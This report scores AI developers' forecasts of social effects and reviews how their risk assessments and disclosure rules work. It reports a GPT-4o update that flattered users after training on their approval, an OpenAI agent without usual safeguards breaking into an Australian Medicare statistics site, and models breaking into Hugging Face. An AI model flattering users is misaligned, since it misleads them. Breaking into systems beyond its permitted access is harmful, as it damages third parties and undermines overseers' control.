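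Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers laid off 1.6 million people in September. The count is a poor measure of AI's effect because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and departments that shrank as people left, and it includes layoffs for which AI was a convenient excuse. Such counts also vary widely from month to month. Another firm's was 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

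Some of the decline in hiring looks like the beginning of what Amodei described. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Goldman strategist Sarah Dong as saying that AI's effect on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months". Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Stanford estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That drop is well short of half, but it is in the group Amodei was worried about.

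Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with Amodei about the near future. In July 2026 McCrory reported that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He wrote, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). But he also found that companies were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

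Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent and produce far more. In June he again warned that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic part of the technology. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but having said all of this, he will be able to quote something accurate whatever happens. His 2025 forecast is the one to score because it includes numbers and a deadline.

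It is too early to call Amodei's prediction wrong, because unemployment can rise quickly. In the US, it doubled from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years after the financial crisis. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027 and think the effect may become clear only in a recession. One of the economists estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could eventually lose their jobs to AI. Even then, Amodei's prediction might not come true, because those workers would not all be unemployed at once.

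The same article describes the opposing view of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He expects AI to change office work as cranes changed construction, with people spending more time checking and supervising. He is an outsider, and his view has been more accurate so far, but the early comparison favors him because slow change looks like no change for several years.

### Emotional reliance

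Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its risks and the tests they ran. In the GPT-4 card, published in March 2023, OpenAI warned about "overreliance". It meant that people might trust the model's answers too much and miss its mistakes, or lose skills they no longer practised. The card did not discuss people becoming attached to the model.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, in August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model. OpenAI wrote that users might form social relationships with the AI and need less contact with other people, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. In early tests, some people had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, and one had said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI promised to study the question.

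OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, in a trial published in March 2025. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

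The voice and the subject both had complicated effects. People who talked about personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. The clearest result was that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot.

That last result has the same weakness as Kraut's first study of families in Pittsburgh. The researchers chose how people talked to ChatGPT but not for how long, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. It therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

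A month later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The following week, it said it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional training signal. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

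Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release. The company launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It also said it had not fully recognised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The thumbs-up resembles Facebook's like button, and by 2025 OpenAI had many years of evidence about what happens when software optimises for clicks of approval. Under the scoring rule, the harm therefore counts as foreseen but dismissed. OpenAI was much quicker than Facebook to explain what had gone wrong, though the flattery was so obvious that the company could hardly have stayed silent.

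In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family and had discussed methods of suicide with him, and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests to release GPT-4o before a competitor's product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old had already sued Character.AI, which offers artificial companions. She agreed to settle in January 2026.

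These lawsuits contain one side's account of individual tragedies, and they can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse or prevent one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. It estimated that the same percentage had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

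The GPT-4o card's prediction was partly right. Some people do form relationships with chatbots, but it is still unclear whether they see less of other people as a result. The card's language was mild, and its discussion of attachment gave readers no reason to expect the lawsuits.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman said he found the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and considered ads a "last resort" for OpenAI. He preferred subscriptions because paying customers know that advertisers are not influencing the answers.

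OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States 21 months later, in February 2026. Brin and Page took about as long to go from warning about advertising to selling it. The advertisements appear below the answers for users of the free version or the cheapest subscription. OpenAI promised to label them and keep them from influencing the answers. It also promised not to sell users' conversations to advertisers or show advertisements to anyone it believed to be under 18, and said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

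Altman's remark is too vague to score as a prediction, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company had run out of other options. But it shows that he saw the danger. Only about one in twenty ChatGPT users reportedly paid for it in 2025, and the rest were expensive to serve. If advertising does distort ChatGPT's answers, that will count as a case where the danger was foreseen but business needs prevailed.

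The promise about time spent matters because OpenAI now has the same incentive that social networks had. Outsiders can see whether advertisements are labeled, but they need internal records to check how OpenAI measures success.

The experiment on hidden persuasion is somewhat reassuring, because people noticed the bias and liked the chatbot less. But the hidden arguments failed partly because basic income seldom came up. Advertisers would not have that problem, since people often ask chatbots about hotels, running shoes and insurance.

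### Essays about large benefits

Amodei made the boldest predictions of benefits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies. He expected biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of its arrival. The results might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by at least 95 percent, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan.

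Some of these claims will be easy to check. Countries record deaths from cancer and infectious diseases, so a fall of 95 percent would be obvious. His hope that poor countries might grow by 20 percent a year will be just as easy to check. The claim about lifespan is harder to check because nobody will have lived to 150 within a decade, so statisticians would have to estimate lifespan from death rates at younger ages. There is no agreed measure for his claims that most mental illness could be cured and that people would have more freedom over their own biology.

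The bigger difficulty is that the predictions count from the arrival of powerful AI, which has no agreed date. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived at the end of 2026, the medical predictions would be due between 2031 and 2036. But researchers disagree about whether current systems meet his definition, and a forecaster who can choose the starting date can always say that the deadline has not passed. All the medical predictions are still unresolved.

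He was far more careful about politics than Zuckerberg or Negroponte had been. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would naturally favour democracy or peace, and argued that democratic countries would have to work for that outcome. He is one of the few builders who promised large benefits without including political ones, which earlier builders had most often got wrong.

Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" has clearer dates. He predicted that within five years, programs that could think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Both uses were common well before the deadline in March 2026. He expected programs to work on assembly lines and perhaps become companions within ten years, and to make scientific discoveries only in the decades after that. Companions and discoveries came much sooner.

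Sam Altman has also misjudged the order in which AI would learn different kinds of work. In 2023 he admitted that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought" (Jones, 2023, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*).

### The scores

| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Language models will lead to writing assistants and better dialogue agents (OpenAI) | None | Hundreds of millions of people use them | Right |
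| February 2019 | People will use language models to produce fake articles and posts (OpenAI) | None | Russian and Iranian propagandists have done so | Right |
| February 2019 | The public will need to become more sceptical of online text (OpenAI) | None | Nobody has defined how sceptical people need to be | Too vague to score |
| March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice (Altman) | March 2026 | Chatbots do both | Right |
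| October 2023 | AI will be superhuman at persuasion (Altman) | None | It beats experts in written conversation | Right |
| October 2023 | This may lead to very strange outcomes (Altman) | None | "Strange" has no agreed meaning | Too vague to score |
| May 2024 | OpenAI will turn to advertising only as a last resort (Altman) | None | Advertisements began in February 2026 | Too vague to score |
| August 2024 | Users might form relationships with AI and need less human contact (OpenAI) | None | Some form relationships, but the effect on human contact is unclear | Partly right |
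| October 2024 | Medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" | Not due | Open |
| January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI that works like a mid-level engineer (Zuckerberg) | End of 2025 | AI wrote a lot of code by then, but engineers still had to direct and check it | Partly right |
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Amodei) | May 2030 | Hiring of young people is weaker in exposed jobs | Open |
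| May 2025 | AI could raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent (Amodei) | May 2030 | The rate is 4.0 percent | Open |
| July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment within a year (McCrory) | July 2027 | The rate has fallen since June | Open |

Axios quotes Zuckerberg's prediction from an interview. It is about what AI would be able to do rather than its social effects, but it is one of the few predictions whose deadline has passed.

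### Which way the errors run

None of these 13 predictions is wrong so far, but that is weak evidence that AI developers can predict social effects. All four correct predictions are about what the software would be able to do or how people would use it. Emotional reliance is the only social effect rated even partly correct, and the largest claims are not due for years. The forecasters of the 1960s were also much more accurate about computers than about society.

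The platforms' builders mostly expected too much good, while AI developers have predicted both large benefits and large harms, sometimes in a single sentence. Amodei told Axios that in one very possible future, cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and a fifth of people don't have jobs. The evidence so far suggests that AI developers expect public harms too soon, as the platforms' builders did with public benefits. OpenAI worried about propaganda from a model that struggled to stay on topic, and unemployment has fallen since Amodei's warning.

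A warning can also be good for business. If a chatbot can replace half of a company's junior staff, the company has a reason to buy it. Lee Vinsel's complaint about "criti-hype" applies to AI at least as well as to social media. Amodei knows that critics accuse him of hype and has asked them to consider what happens if he is right. He also suggested that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. His sincerity doesn't make the forecast accurate, and the forecast may appeal to employers and investors even if he never intended that.

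AI developers have repeated one of the social media platforms' errors, which was to focus on misuse and overlook problems with the product itself. In 2019 OpenAI listed harms that malicious users might cause with its model, such as fraud and propaganda, much as Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 about people who had misused Facebook's tools. But when an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, the cause was OpenAI's own training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its customers' approval, and the customers in its trial had liked the result.

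## Whether the platform record carries over to AI developers

Like Facebook before it, an AI developer chooses the questions, methods and publication date of its own assessments, and it usually earns more if they find little harm. When OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT, for example, nobody outside the company had a say in which tests it ran.

Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, compares AI chatbots with social media in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Belli points out that developers even define what counts as harmful behaviour. A company that defined emotional reliance as talking to a chatbot for more than eight hours a day could truthfully report that hardly any of its users were reliant.

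Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a completely honest developer faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once people can see the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping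 it obstruct controls.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had warned about such attachment a year earlier, when it had less evidence but could have withdrawn the model much more easily.

Collingridge's main answer was to choose technologies that people can correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping alternatives available and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. They complain that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies. Companies can correct some AI products quickly, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing its flattering update after three days. But a few companies run the most popular chatbots, and nobody can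 recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

The dilemma is also less severe when a new harm resembles an old one. Genus and Stirling explain that knowledge of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes, even if they know little about the new technology. AI developers have such knowledge about advertising and about software optimized for users' approval. They have much less knowledge that would help them predict what happens if a machine can do most office work.

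### Base rates from mines and medicines

In many countries, a company that wants to build a mine or a dam must first publish a statement predicting the project's environmental effects, and it usually pays the consultants who write the statement. The ecologist Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 statements in Australia, compared their predictions with what happened, and found the predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*.

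In Buckley's 1991 paper, important predictions that included a number and could be tested were 44 percent accurate on average, measured by how close they came to the actual impacts. Accuracy averaged 33 percent where the impact was worse than predicted and 53 percent elsewhere, so the larger errors tended to make projects look safer than they were. Buckley could test a prediction only where someone had monitored the site afterwards, and monitored projects may not be typical.

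A British study had more favourable results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. Only 488 could be checked, and the study judged 383 of those, or 79 percent, accurate or nearly accurate. "Nearly accurate" is a more generous standard than Buckley's. The other 377 predictions may have been better or worse, but they should not count in a company's favour, because no one can show that an uncheckable prediction was wrong.

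*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), adds that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but more often get its size wrong, and that many reports hide their uncertainty. Environmental assessors work from a familiar list of subjects, such as water, noise and wildlife. AI developers have no agreed list of social effects, so they are probably more likely to leave one out, as OpenAI did with emotional attachment in the GPT-4 system card.

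The evidence on funding and research results is strongest in medicine. For Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often.

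Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks of method and were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something those checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Part of the difference may not be bias, because companies prefer to test drugs they already have reason to think work.

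The review has much less evidence on harms, which are closer to what an AI impact assessment covers. Only four papers compared reports of harm, and their results were compatible with sponsored studies being anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93 times as likely as other studies to favour the product.

None of these figures applies directly to AI. Drug makers and mining companies answer to regulators who decide whether a product or project may go ahead, and there are accepted ways to measure blood pressure or water quality. An AI developer predicting loneliness usually has neither a regulator nor an accepted measure. Its assessments would probably be less accurate than these base rates suggest, but nobody has tested enough of them to know.

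### Reasons to trust AI developers more

AI developers have nevertheless done several things that the platforms' founders did not. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 before releasing the full model, whereas Zuckerberg's 2012 letter had no such warning. Developers now publish test results with each major model. They also give some outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The first evaluators had started by November.

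Developers also have better data than the telephone companies did, such as OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment and Anthropic's on the tasks people automate. But conversations show only part of someone's life. OpenAI can see that a user talks to ChatGPT every night, for example, but can seldom tell whether the user would otherwise have phoned a friend.

AI companies have been somewhat quicker to protect children, according to ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026). OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers in August 2026, nearly four years after launching ChatGPT. The accounts ban romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and did not introduce teen accounts there until 2024. Still, a child who was 13 when ChatGPT launched was 16 or 17 by the time OpenAI introduced its teen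 accounts. According to the report, AI companies may have moved faster because social media had already attracted lawsuits and regulation. If so, the platforms' record has improved AI developers' behaviour, which is a reason not to assume that they will repeat it.

Outsiders, however, find it harder to study chatbots than social networks. Belli explains that researchers can collect public posts to see what a platform recommends, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can ask people to donate their conversations, but someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to volunteer. They can also send a chatbot their own test messages, but they learn little from a few invented conversations about what happens over months of real use. Companies have a much stronger privacy argument for withholding private conversations than Meta had for restricting access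 to public posts.

### Warnings as marketing and lobbying

A warning can influence the law as well as advertise a product's power. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself.

In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked to Politico. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

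Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Cochrane review suggests this protection is weak, since sponsors do not normally tie medical researchers' pay to results either.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. It argues that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it would be with no new law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026)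 quotes his reply and objects that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

The draft does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere, since a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to propose any power to block its own models. But readers can use it to compare the size of the danger a company describes with the restrictions it is willing to accept, which is a more useful test than sincerity. In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A law that applies only when a risk is imminent is a modest response to a danger of that size.

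### What researchers foresee about their own work

Developers' assessments also depend on whether computing researchers think about harm at all. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading AI conferences. Fifteen percent of the papers explained how the work met a social need, and 1 percent discussed possible negative effects.

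One of the conferences, NeurIPS, tried to change this in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, studied a sample and found that researchers raised privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but differed greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that researchers needed clearer guidance and better incentives to write useful ones. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist after a year.

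Do, Pang, Jiang and Reinecke interviewed 20 computer scientists for *"That's important, but..."* (2023). Most thought it was important to consider unintended consequences, but few did so. They had no established method for it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Baran had made a similar complaint about engineers in 1968.

These studies show that researchers can name harms when required to, which suggests that some "unforeseen" effects are ones that nobody was asked to look for. The studies did not test whether the predictions came true. Ashurst's collection could be used to test this, since the predictions all date from the same year and the researchers had to make them. Twenty interviews are too few to give reliable percentages. Academics are also an imperfect guide to companies, where staff know more about users but have more to lose by delaying a product.

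### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a developer could foresee social effects even with good intentions and enough time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades and to depend on institutions as well as on what the software can do.

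A hospital, for example, might buy a program that reads scans as well as a doctor. The effect on patients and jobs would then depend on who was liable for mistakes, whether insurers paid for the program's work and what the hospital did with the time saved. The developer controls none of these, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, its safety tests could be excellent and its forecast for health care still poor. Slow adoption would also ease Collingridge's dilemma by giving people time to notice problems before everyone depends on the technology.

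The argument works better for jobs than for personal use. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within three years, and a lonely person could confide in it without waiting for any institution to change its procedures. Emotional reliance can therefore spread about as fast as the product. Facebook also reached people directly, so its history is a better guide to companion chatbots than to AI in offices.

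### Three months to tell Australia

Companies can disclose only the harms they have noticed. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out a task by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

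Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a government address for security tips | 83 |
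| 11 September | Government staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, so for the first 54 days it apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then took another 29 days to tell the victim. These are different failures, and under the scoring rule only the 29 days count as "known and not disclosed". The government caused some of the later delay, though it might have reacted faster if OpenAI had contacted a senior official instead of an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken too long, as reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

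OpenAI took 83 days to report a break-in, far less than the five years or so that Meta's unfavourable results from Project Mercury stayed private. But a break-in has a date, a victim and a record in a computer's logs, all of which a gradual effect on millions of people lacks. A company may therefore take much longer to report that kind of harm, or never look for it.

### What the rules require at the end of 2026

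California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. When they release a powerful new model, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But Belli notes that the company still chooses the method, and no third party has to confirm the results.

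SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law could therefore expose a company that hid evidence that its model could help build a biological weapon. It would not have covered the flattering update to ChatGPT. It would probably not have required a report on the Medicare breach either, because nobody was hurt, and any report would have gone to California. A separate state law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

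The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. These risks include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so they could include emotional reliance. Companies may concentrate on the four risks singled out in the EU's voluntary code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

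The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to fix problems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai). It can also restrict a model's availability and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

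According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. American courts used the same power to demand information from Meta, but the Commission does not have to wait for a lawsuit.

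The EU still has to know what to ask for, and its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

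Amodei's November proposal would go further than either law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as an early outline for legislation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the details. Companies would have to assess a powerful model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and the government could block its training or release. Every leading developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. Two further rules would limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI and how fast the whole industry advanced.

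| Kind of miss | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Unlikely to catch it | Might catch it early, through incident reports | Might catch it, if outside testers try something new |
| Foreseen but dismissed | Could catch it, if a published plan leaves out a known catastrophic risk | Could catch it, if the Commission challenges the company's assessment | Could catch it, if outside testers disagree with the company |
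| Foreseen but overridden by business needs | Could catch it only if an employee speaks up | Could catch it, if the Commission obtains records of the decision | Most likely to catch it, because evaluators could see managers' reasons |
| Known and not disclosed | Could catch it for catastrophic risks | Could catch it, if the Commission asks for the right documents | Could catch it, if evaluators are free to publish |

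The embedded evaluators are the most important addition, because they could see managers override a warning as it happened. Their value would depend on who paid them, who could dismiss them and what they could publish. Amodei's outside tests would also focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. An evaluator told to look for those threats might have no reason to object when a company decided to make its chatbot more flattering.

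*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but a Columbia University professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted some of the measures itself. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it to help improve later ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and safety. No law requires Anthropic to continue either practice or to keep its evaluators, so it could end the evaluators' access as easily as Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data.
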